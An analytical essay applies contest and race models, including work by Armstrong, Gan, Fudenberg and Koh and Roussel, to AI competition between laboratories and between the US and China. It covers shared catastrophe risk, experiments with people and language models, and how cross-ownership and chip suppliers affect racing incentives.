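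In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that American fears of China rest partly on misunderstandings. She accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but points out that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. She is also sceptical of claims that China is winning back its researchers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear threshold, the United States could justify spending more no matter how much it already spends.

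Disagreement about the future can therefore produce very different conclusions from the same six-month gap. Suppose there is a probability q that the first lead is decisive, in which case the winner gets 90 and the loser suffers a harm of 30. Otherwise, the loser soon catches up and receives 60. Total spending is then

15 + 45q

If both sides are sure that the loser will catch up, they spend 15. A one in five chance of a decisive lead raises this to 24, and the certainty of one raises it to 60. A government may therefore spend heavily to prevent a decisive lead even if it doesn't expect one.

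### Are the United States and China after the same prize?

The Bloomberg analysts describe American laboratories as using plentiful chips to push performance as far as possible, and Chinese laboratories as accepting somewhat weaker performance for lower costs. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Heffernan reports that Chinese models often led in usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many developers' models.

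Qian argues that people confuse these competitions when they cite China's success in adoption or open-weight models as evidence that the United States cannot risk slowing down at the frontier, because much of that success contributes little to frontier progress. A country could lead in one competition while trailing in another. In early December, American companies led overall, but the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese leader by Raschka's measure.

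Different priorities reduce conflict much only if they are very different. Suppose there are two prizes, the most capable model and the widest adoption, and each side spends separately on each. If both sides value each prize at 45, they spend 45 in all. If the United States values the most capable model at 60 and adoption at 30, and China's values are the reverse, they still spend 40. At values of 80 and 10, spending falls to about 18, and each side has an eight in nine chance of winning the prize it cares about more.

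It is unclear how far the Chinese approach reflects different goals. A company with few chips has to be efficient whatever its goals, and giving models away is a common way for a follower to win users from a leader. Chinese laboratories' goals would be clearer if they obtained enough chips to match American spending. If they then trained much larger models and stopped publishing the weights, their present efficiency and openness would look like tactics in a contest for the same prize.

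## What changes if the race can destroy the prize?

Racing may raise the chance of a disaster, such as losing control of advanced AI, that leaves nobody with a prize. Rivals who would all lose from such a disaster have a reason to hold back even without an agreement, but each still ignores the danger it creates for the others. Recent models differ on whether that reason is strong enough to slow a race, mainly because they differ in how much the players expect to lose and whether they can respond to one another's moves.

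### Shared danger in the running example

Treat each side as one player, and suppose that each unit of total spending lowers the chance that any prize survives by h. If S is total spending, the prize survives with probability 1 − hS. A side with spite σ subtracts σ times its rival's winnings from its own, so its payoff is

(1 − hS) · V · (X − σY)/S − X

A side adds effort until one more unit brings no further gain. Since the sides are equal, this happens when

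V(1 + σ)/(2S) = 1 + hV

and total spending is therefore

V(1 + σ) / (2(1 + hV))

Without spite, this is the formula for a growing prize with g = −hV, because the danger shrinks the expected prize as spending rises. The table uses hV = 0.5, so each unit spent lowers the chance of survival by 1/180.

| V = 90, each side one player | Total spending | Chance that the prize survives | Joint net gain |
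|---|---|---|---|
| No danger, no spite | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Danger, no spite | 30 | 0.83 | 45 |
| Danger, σ = 0.5 | 45 | 0.75 | 22.5 |
| Danger, σ = 1 | 60 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Danger, agreement to spend nothing | 0 | 1 | 90 |

The danger cuts the two sides' total spending from 45 to 30. At that level, one more unit of spending would cost a side 1 directly and another 0.25 by making the prize less likely to survive. It would also raise the side's chance of winning by a sixtieth, which is worth 1.25 because the prize is now worth 75 on average. Each side stops there because the gain only equals its own cost, and it ignores the 0.25 that its extra unit would cost its rival. If the sides set their spending by agreement, they would take that loss into account, along with the fact that equal increases leave their chances of winning unchanged.

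Spite weakens this restraint. At σ = 0.5, spending returns to 45, the level without danger, and at σ = 1 it is 60. A side with σ = 1 and an even chance of winning is indifferent to a disaster, because its rival's loss of expected winnings offsets its own. It spends less than an equally spiteful side would without danger only because there is less to win.

A disaster could also destroy things the sides already have. If these are worth K to each side and there is no spite, total spending falls to V/(2(1 + hV + hK)). With K = 90, total spending is 22.5 and the chance of survival rises to 0.88. Rivals who expect to lose more from the same disaster therefore take less risk.

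### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of this problem. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

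A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which in the running example corresponds to a loser that gets nothing and feels no spite. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Those values correspond to positive σ in the table above.

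Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth s · e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team wins. The two balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Risk is higher when there are more teams or more enmity, and lower when skill matters more than cutting corners (a high μ). For two teams with μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

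| What teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their relative positions, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks to catch up. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. Teams can then use information to judge how close the race is, but not to respond to a rival that slows down.

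In later models, the race can last several rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two players repeatedly choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and earn income from their products along the way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counts a disaster as a loss instead of giving it a value of zero. It also cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence that the laboratories are trading safety for speed, although a company may close a team for other reasons.

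### Gan's three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much of a race's danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from laboratories ignoring the harm they might do to others. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

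Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Knowledge from safety research reduces both dangers. Slower development leaves more time to build this knowledge before each advance, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the danger from longer use.

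The prize is commercial leadership. If a laboratory reaches the end of the takeoff in month T, its chance of winning is

e^(−κT) / (the sum of the same term for all laboratories)

where κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Under Tullock's formula, chances depend on the ratio of efforts, whereas here they depend on the number of months between arrivals. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of a third. A laboratory that loses the contest still has a valuable business, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys everything for all of them.

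Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. With N laboratories, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them, the requirement is only r. With Gan's numbers, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, a measure that adds up the risk from each month. This has three parts:

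- 0.25 comes from impatience, which also applies under a common rule.
- 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- 7.5 comes from the contest, because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize.

| Three laboratories, 75% risk at full speed | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
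|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Removing only the contest closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. But removing the contest after the hazard externality closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. When a laboratory counts only a third of the danger, every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, weighs three times as much relative to the danger.

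| Assumed risk at full speed | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower risk, then, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does on average.

These inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether real laboratories face one that strong.

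No value of κ produces the assumed race if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or its risk is below about 12%. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, though these estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, partly because Gan counts only the laboratories' interests and not what customers would gain from better models.

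### Open publication, more laboratories and partial restraint

Gan finds that if all laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace even with no limit on speed. They would share one frontier, so none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's models equally, so the laboratory would weigh the danger in full.

This is consistent with the earlier result that rivals spend less when the loser can copy the winner. But real publication comes late and leaves out private research. Findings also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan's model omits. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the result doesn't cover what criminals might do with published methods.

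More laboratories can make the race faster. Two laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows. These figures assume that adding laboratories doesn't change the total danger at any given research share. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, the research share need not rise, but total risk still does in the cases Gan calculated.

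Restraint by one laboratory helps much less than a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The White House Accord would not slow Gan's race, because it concerns safety checks and lets each company choose its own speed. If every laboratory devoted 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall to 54%, but the laboratories would respond by devoting 75% to capability research. With the same safety share, a common rule would reduce the risk to 4%.

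Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or outperform people on a wide range of mental tasks, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win.

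Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, but with many it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one firm can credibly promise to slow down, its rivals will slow down too. But in Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize, and in the baseline they do not respond to a small cut by one laboratory.

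Competition may even slow AI down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early to gain an advantage, but may also wait for their rivals to try it first. A firm that waits is free riding on its rivals, because it learns from the risks they have taken.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share once and keep it. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course, which may let them slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

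In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the earliest point at which a firm would stop if it knew its rival would advance no further. A firm can safely stop there, because its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

If firms notice a stop only after a long delay, this reasoning fails, and racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can initially make matters worse, because each firm may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop.

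In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can "pace" themselves by staying level with it.

Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. Profits then grow by 5% a year if both firms pace themselves to match safety research. If the firms start level with safety research, pacing pays better only when the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant risk of more than 5% a year. Even then, a firm may race if it expects its rival to.

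Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three ranges of danger. When the danger is low, firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so a firm that is behind cannot reduce it by pausing, and the leader has to act first. Patience and faster safety research favour pacing. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices.

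### States deciding whether to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest might lead states to stop developing superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in almost every economically important field. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1.

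A simplified version for two equal states shows why C matters. Suppose a state that races while the other pauses is certain to win, two states that make the same choice have equal chances, and losing is worth nothing. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 2.3. Each state then prefers to pause if the other does. But if one races, the other gains nothing by pausing, because pausing would leave the risk at 15% and give up any chance of winning. If losing were worth 0.3, a mutual pause would become stable once C exceeded about 1.3.

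The full model also allows one state to be ahead and makes it uncertain who will win. Depending on C and the size of the lead, it produces four situations:

- Both states pause, because each thinks a catastrophe would be too costly.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but racing is also stable.
- The leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

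Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more likely to see C as high, citing expert warnings and opinion polls. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, but this is only indirect evidence about governments. President Trump's opposition to slowing down in September 2026 suggests that American policy still gives more weight to losing the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently little room for a moratorium. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

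### Why the models disagree

| Model | Players | Can they respond to a rival's moves? | How much can a catastrophe cost a player? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams | No | Everything it could win | More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk |
| Gan | Laboratories | No | Its prize and its business | Laboratories race far faster than they would under a common rule |
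| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two firms | Yes | All future profits | High danger leads firms to pace themselves |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | No | More than it could win | States may pause if C is high enough |

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both involve commercial firms that a disaster would ruin, but their conclusions about high danger differ. One reason is that Gan's laboratories cannot reward a rival for slowing down or react if it speeds up. Another is that every laboratory in Gan's model creates danger, so one that slows down is still exposed to the others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. If the leader pauses, the danger continues at first but shrinks as safety research catches up, unless the rival overtakes the leader.

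In Roussel and colleagues' model, states cannot respond to each other either, but they may pause because they can lose more than they could win. A company's owners can lose only the company and perhaps their lives, while a government may also care about the whole population. Governments could therefore be more cautious than firms facing the same danger, unless they also fear that losing the race would put their country under a rival's control.

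The models also imply different policies. If Gan is right, voluntary restraint by a few companies would achieve little, and governments would need a rule that binds every company. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that a reliable way to check whether rivals had stopped could be enough. For Roussel and colleagues, much depends on convincing governments that a catastrophe would be worse than losing the race.

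### People and language models in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved them one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

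The player who was further ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of the player's choices that were Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

The researchers found no difference in caution between the 60% and 90% treatments, although they had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more cautious. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The size of the prize may help explain this. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same expects 59 in total. A single Unsafe choice breaks the tie and raises this to about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

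Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had just chosen it. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when first-round choices were left out. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

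Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and added races with three to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules well but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. The models' choices could change when the researchers did the arithmetic for them or relabelled the answers, even though the game was the same.

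The models had no common strategy. Even two with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond differently to risk, to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Unsafe choices did not consistently rise or fall as the number of players increased. Even a consistent trend would be hard to attribute to competition, because the payoffs also change with the number of players. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 a round in a five-player race.

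In both experiments, recklessness could destroy only the winner's own reward, not a rival's earnings. The experiments therefore test whether competition encourages private risk-taking, not whether a shared danger restrains it. A closer test of shared danger would make every Unsafe choice raise the chance that both players lose everything.

### Members within each player

All of these studies treat each laboratory, firm or state as a single player, and in the experiments one person or one language model represents a whole company. They therefore leave out free riding among allies and any loyalty that rivalry might create, both of which affect the danger.

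Suppose that each side in the running example has three members who share the prize equally and feel no spite. If w = 1 + α(n − 1), total spending is

Vw / (2(n + hVw))

| Cohesion (α) | Spending without danger | Spending with danger (hV = 0.5) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12.9 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 22.5 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 17% |

Members of cohesive sides give more weight to the danger of destroying the prize, which cuts their spending by a third, compared with a seventh for divided sides. Cohesive sides still run more than twice the risk that divided sides do, because they spend much more on winning.

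However, cohesion can also help with work that makes everyone safer. Suppose one unit of safety work raises the prize's chance of survival by a thirtieth. That unit is then worth 3 to all six members together, 1.5 to one side and 0.5 to one member. A fully cohesive side would do the work, but a member who cared only about itself would not. Whether cohesion reduces the overall danger therefore depends on how much safety work it leads to and how much it intensifies the race.

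Adding laboratories to Gan's race speeds them up because each can win the prize for itself, but when a side is divided into more members, they spend less because they share the prize with their allies. Both effects may apply to American laboratories, since having more of them could speed up the race for customers but reduce the effort each puts into a national contest with China.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state can pause simply by deciding to. But the American government would have to make Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies stop, and each company would be as tempted to break a pause as to break a truce.

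## What changes when members have a stake in both sides?

In the basic model, every member belongs to one side. In AI, however, investors own shares in competing laboratories, chip makers sell to most of them, researchers change employers, and some states work with both the United States and China. Having a stake in more than one side, called cross-cutting membership, can calm a contest or intensify it. Owners who profit whichever side wins have a reason to hold back, but a supplier that profits from both sides' spending may encourage more of it. Some ties are too weak to matter, and governments can break others.

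### Shared owners and shared suppliers

Treat each side in the running example as one player, so that the two together spend 45. Suppose the same investors own parts of both, and each side therefore gives weight c to its rival's payoff. If S is total spending, the first side's payoff is

V · X/S − X + c(V · Y/S − Y)

Whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, and each side now counts a fraction c of that loss. It stops adding effort when (1 − c)V · Y/S² = 1, which gives total spending of

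(1 − c)V / 2

When c is one third, the sides spend 30. Out-group spite of σ multiplies spending by 1 + σ, and shared ownership multiplies it by 1 − c, so shared ownership has the same effect as out-group spite of −c.

Now suppose instead that both sides buy from one supplier, which keeps a fraction m of everything they spend as profit. If each side gives weight w to that profit, the first side's payoff is V · X/S − X + wm(X + Y), and total spending is

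V / (2(1 − wm))

With w = 1 and m = 0.5, spending doubles from 45 to 90. Half of spending is the supplier's profit in both cases, so the resources used up also double, from 22.5 to 45. A government might give a supplier some weight because it pays taxes and employs citizens, but counting its profit in full is an extreme case. At w = 0.2, spending rises only to 50.

| Tie between the sides (V = 90) | Total spending |
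|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| One side owns a third of the other | 36 |
| Each side gives a weight of one third to the other | 30 |
| Each side counts a shared supplier's profit in full (m = 0.5) | 90 |
| Both of the last two ties | 60 |

When both ties exist, they cancel out if c equals wm.

### When one competitor owns part of another

If only the first side owns a third of its rival, it spends 14.4 and the rival spends 21.6. The first side's own expected gain falls slightly, from 22.5 to 21.6, while the rival's rises to 32.4. The first side receives a third of the rival's gain, but most of the benefit goes to the rival's other shareholders.

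Konrad (2005), in *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions*, notes this general tendency and looks for cases in which buying the shares is still profitable. He studies "silent" stakes, which are below one half and give no control, in contests that the highest spender always wins.

Suppose three companies value a contract at 90, 88 and 80. By Konrad's formulas, the first two compete, the third stays out, and only the first expects a profit, of 2. If the first company owns 30% of the second, it does better by withdrawing. The second then competes with the third and expects a profit of 8, of which 2.4 goes to the first. Total spending falls only from 87 to 76, because the third company has taken the first one's place. The third company may now win the contract, even though it values it least.

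Owning a stake in a rival softens competition only with that rival. Konrad's first company still values winning in full against anyone else. American companies that own shares in one another may therefore compete less among themselves but just as hard against Chinese developers. Their shareholdings would work like cohesion in a contest between national blocs. In the running example, if the three American members each gave their allies' payoffs a weight of one third and the Chinese members gave theirs none, American spending would rise from 7.5 to 11.7 and total spending from 15 to 18.75.

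The formula for shared ownership also applies to research. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes a patent race in which each firm's investment determines its chance of making a discovery at any moment, and the first to succeed gets the patent. If the firms are patient, this race is equivalent to a Tullock contest. But little research seems to exist on overlapping ownership in such races, so the formula lacks a direct test.

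Shared owners also benefit when one company learns from another's work. If each unit that one side spends gives its rival knowledge worth 0.5, a c of one third reduces total spending only to 36, compared with 30 when there is no such learning.

### Selling to both sides

Vesperoni (2014), in *War profiteering*, asks when an arms dealer who cares only about money should supply both sides of a conflict. The dealer offers each side some weapons at a fixed price, and each side can accept or refuse. If the two sides' shares of the contested resource always add up to the whole, and weapons are cheap enough to produce, the dealer earns the most by arming both.

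In the running example, each side gets 45 if neither is armed. A side that arms alone takes all 90, so it would pay up to 45 for weapons. If its rival is armed, a side without weapons gets nothing, so it would again pay up to 45. The dealer can earn 45 from one customer or 90 from two. When both buy, they split the prize equally, as they would have without weapons, and pay all of it to the dealer.

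The dealer may prefer to arm only one side if fighting damages what the sides are fighting over, because arming both could leave them less to pay with. Vesperoni therefore considers the original assumption, that fighting does no such damage, better suited to an arms race than to a war. He also treats sales to both sides as a sign of a commercial motive, because a seller with political aims would supply only the side it favoured.

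Rivals sometimes supply each other, and *Trading Arms With the Enemy* finds that such sales can benefit both. If the two start with large resources, the trade may change neither the intensity of their conflict nor the balance of power. But Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) find in *Trade and Insecure Resources* that when states dispute a resource such as oil or water, free trade can lead them to arm so much more that the cost of the extra arms exceeds the gains from trading.

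The prospect of working together after a contest can also make the sides spend more on winning it. Suppose the winner of a contract worth 90 can hire the loser for part of the work, which creates a further gain of 30. If the winner keeps three quarters of that gain, winning is worth 105 more than losing and the sides spend 52.5. If the winner keeps a quarter, the difference is 75 and they spend 37.5. Meland and Straume (2007), in *Outsourcing in contests*, likewise find that subcontracting raises total effort when the winner expects a large enough share of the gain.

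### Cross-cutting ties in feuds and civil wars

Anthropologists proposed an explanation for why overlapping loyalties restrain conflict long before economists modelled them. In the lecture *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), Max Gluckman drew on E. E. Evans-Pritchard's studies of the Nuer, a cattle-herding people in what is now South Sudan. He argued that customs divide people in some relationships and reunite them in others. A man might have a duty to avenge a relative against the group his sister had married into, or the group he lived among. People in this position had good reason to press for compensation instead of revenge.

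The political scientists Gubler and Selway (2012) tested a similar idea on civil wars in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, using data from over 100 countries. They found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion cut across ethnic lines than where they did not. They argue that rebel leaders have trouble mobilising people in countries with these crosscutting divisions because potential fighters are less likely to share nationalist goals, and because the ethnic group communicates less and has less control over its members.

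This differs from shared ownership because Gubler and Selway's fighters need not care about the other side at all. The ties make their own side harder to organise, which in the model's terms lowers cohesion (α) and leaves more room for free riding. However, the comparison is between countries, and those with cross-cutting divisions may be more peaceful for other reasons.

Cross-cutting ties may also shift conflict to a different divide instead of preventing it. *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, another study of over 100 countries, finds support for the view that ethnic conflict is more likely when inequality is mainly between ethnic groups, and class conflict is more likely when it is mainly within them. If the same investors came to own all the AI laboratories, the laboratories might compete less, but disputes between their owners and everyone else might grow.

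Preventing conflict inside a group is also different from preventing conflict with outsiders. In *Internal and External Conflict and Violence*, Ross (1985) examined 90 preindustrial societies and found a moderate tendency for the two kinds of conflict to occur together. He links whether they occur together to the strength and pattern of cross-cutting ties. American laboratories could thus have many ties to one another and share investors without this making a conflict with China less likely.

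### Networks of allies and enemies

Theorists of structural balance study states with friends on both sides of a rivalry by looking at groups of three. If the Emirates are friendly with both the United States and China while those two are hostile, the three relationships are "unbalanced". They would become balanced if the Emirates turned against one power or if the two powers reconciled. The theory's rules, such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", don't favour reconciliation.

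*Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of this research, describes early models in which states adjusted how friendly they were to one another according to these rules. The states ended up in one bloc or two, and both friendship and hostility intensified. The review also recounts Alvin Saperstein's argument that applying the rule about enemies mechanically provokes war, because it builds coalitions against a common target. A more flexible version of the rule weakened this effect.

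In one economic model of alliances that the review describes, a participant fights harder when its enemies are strong and less hard when its allies are strong, because it can free ride on them. A state that supplies two rivals makes each a stronger ally to its friends and a more dangerous enemy to its opponents, so the supply can raise some participants' effort and lower others'.

Members may also benefit from funding one another. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (2024) shows that, under mild conditions on who is fighting whom, a participant can transfer resources to any other in a way that benefits them both. The transfer may leave their common opponents worse off.

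A laboratory cannot always choose how much effort to direct at each opponent, because one new model competes with both American and Chinese products. *Effort Discrimination and Curvature of Contest Technology in Conflict Networks* (Sun, Xu and Zhou, 2023) compares contestants who must make the same effort in every battle with contestants who can vary it. Under Tullock's formula, it finds that total effort and payoffs are the same in both cases if the network is sufficiently symmetric. The network of AI companies and states is probably not that symmetric, because a few companies supply many others.

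### One person on two teams

In the group-contest model, each side can spend just as much even when one person belongs to both. Suppose that each side in the running example still has three members who share the prize equally, but one member is common to both, so there are only five people. This member receives 30 whoever wins and therefore contributes nothing. The other two members of each side still have stakes of 30 and make up the difference, so each side still spends 7.5.

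Under the weakest-link rule, the same person would end the contest, because one member contributing nothing leaves each side with no strength and nobody else with a reason to spend. A shared member also reduces spending when everyone is fully cohesive and efforts add up. Total spending then falls from 45 to 30, because members no longer need to win on behalf of an ally who benefits whichever side wins.

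No published experiment seems to have varied the overlap between rival sides and measured what they spent on conflict. *Naturally occurring enhancements to competition for talent in teams* (Ramalingam, Stoddard and Walker, 2021) comes nearest. Two teams of three shared one member, and each of the five students had 20 tokens to keep or contribute in every round. A contributed token returned 0.6 tokens to each person in the team that received it. In one version, the shared member could contribute to both teams. In the other, they had to choose one team each round but still benefited from both.

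Contributions were 52% of the maximum when the shared member could divide their contributions between teams and 62% when they had to choose one team, but this difference was not statistically significant. The chosen team contributed 72%, significantly more than teams that shared the member. Giving the shared member twice as many tokens raised overall contributions to 66%, though the evidence for this increase was weak. The other members may have contributed more because they had more to gain by attracting this person's support.

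The teams were producing something useful, so their extra effort was not waste. To measure conflict spending, researchers could have the same five people compete for a prize and compare their total spending with that of two teams with no shared member. If people cared only about themselves, sharing a member would not change the total. If sharing a member lowered the total, that would suggest that loyalty had been driving some of the spending.

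### Investors in several laboratories

Some AI companies already own parts of their competitors. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while developing their own models. In November 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which already owned a large part of OpenAI, said it would invest up to $5 billion. As part of the agreement, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

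Konrad's result doesn't require the owner to control its rival, because the owner changes its own behaviour. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, with no votes and no board seat, according to court documents that became public that year. It could not have used those shares to slow Anthropic down, but they would give Google some reason to compete less hard. In a contest between just these two, the stake would reduce total spending from 45 to 41.6, assuming that Google's managers gave it full weight. This is a small effect, and managers whose pay depends on the success of Google's own products might ignore it.

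The reply applies more strongly to investors that don't build models. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. It has no effort of its own to reduce, so its interest in avoiding waste matters only if it can persuade the laboratories' managers to share that interest.

Amazon's reported role in the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic also suggests that a stake in a competitor has limited influence on how the investor treats it, although an investor can sincerely want a dangerous flaw fixed.

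### Nvidia between Washington and Chinese customers

Nvidia is both an investor in AI laboratories and a supplier to them, which gives it opposing interests in how much they spend. Suppose it owns a fraction θ of each of two laboratories and keeps a fraction m of their spending as profit. When spending rises by one unit, Nvidia loses θ as an owner and gains m as a supplier. It therefore benefits from a more intense contest whenever its profit margin is larger than its ownership share. Nvidia's gross margin has been well over half, far more than its share of any leading laboratory. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a similar position when they rent computing power to the laboratories they part-own.

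In the formula, a supplier's profit raises spending only if the sides themselves give it weight, so Nvidia's profit doesn't necessarily make the laboratories spend more. They have little reason to give it weight, but the American government may have one. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. That August it allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

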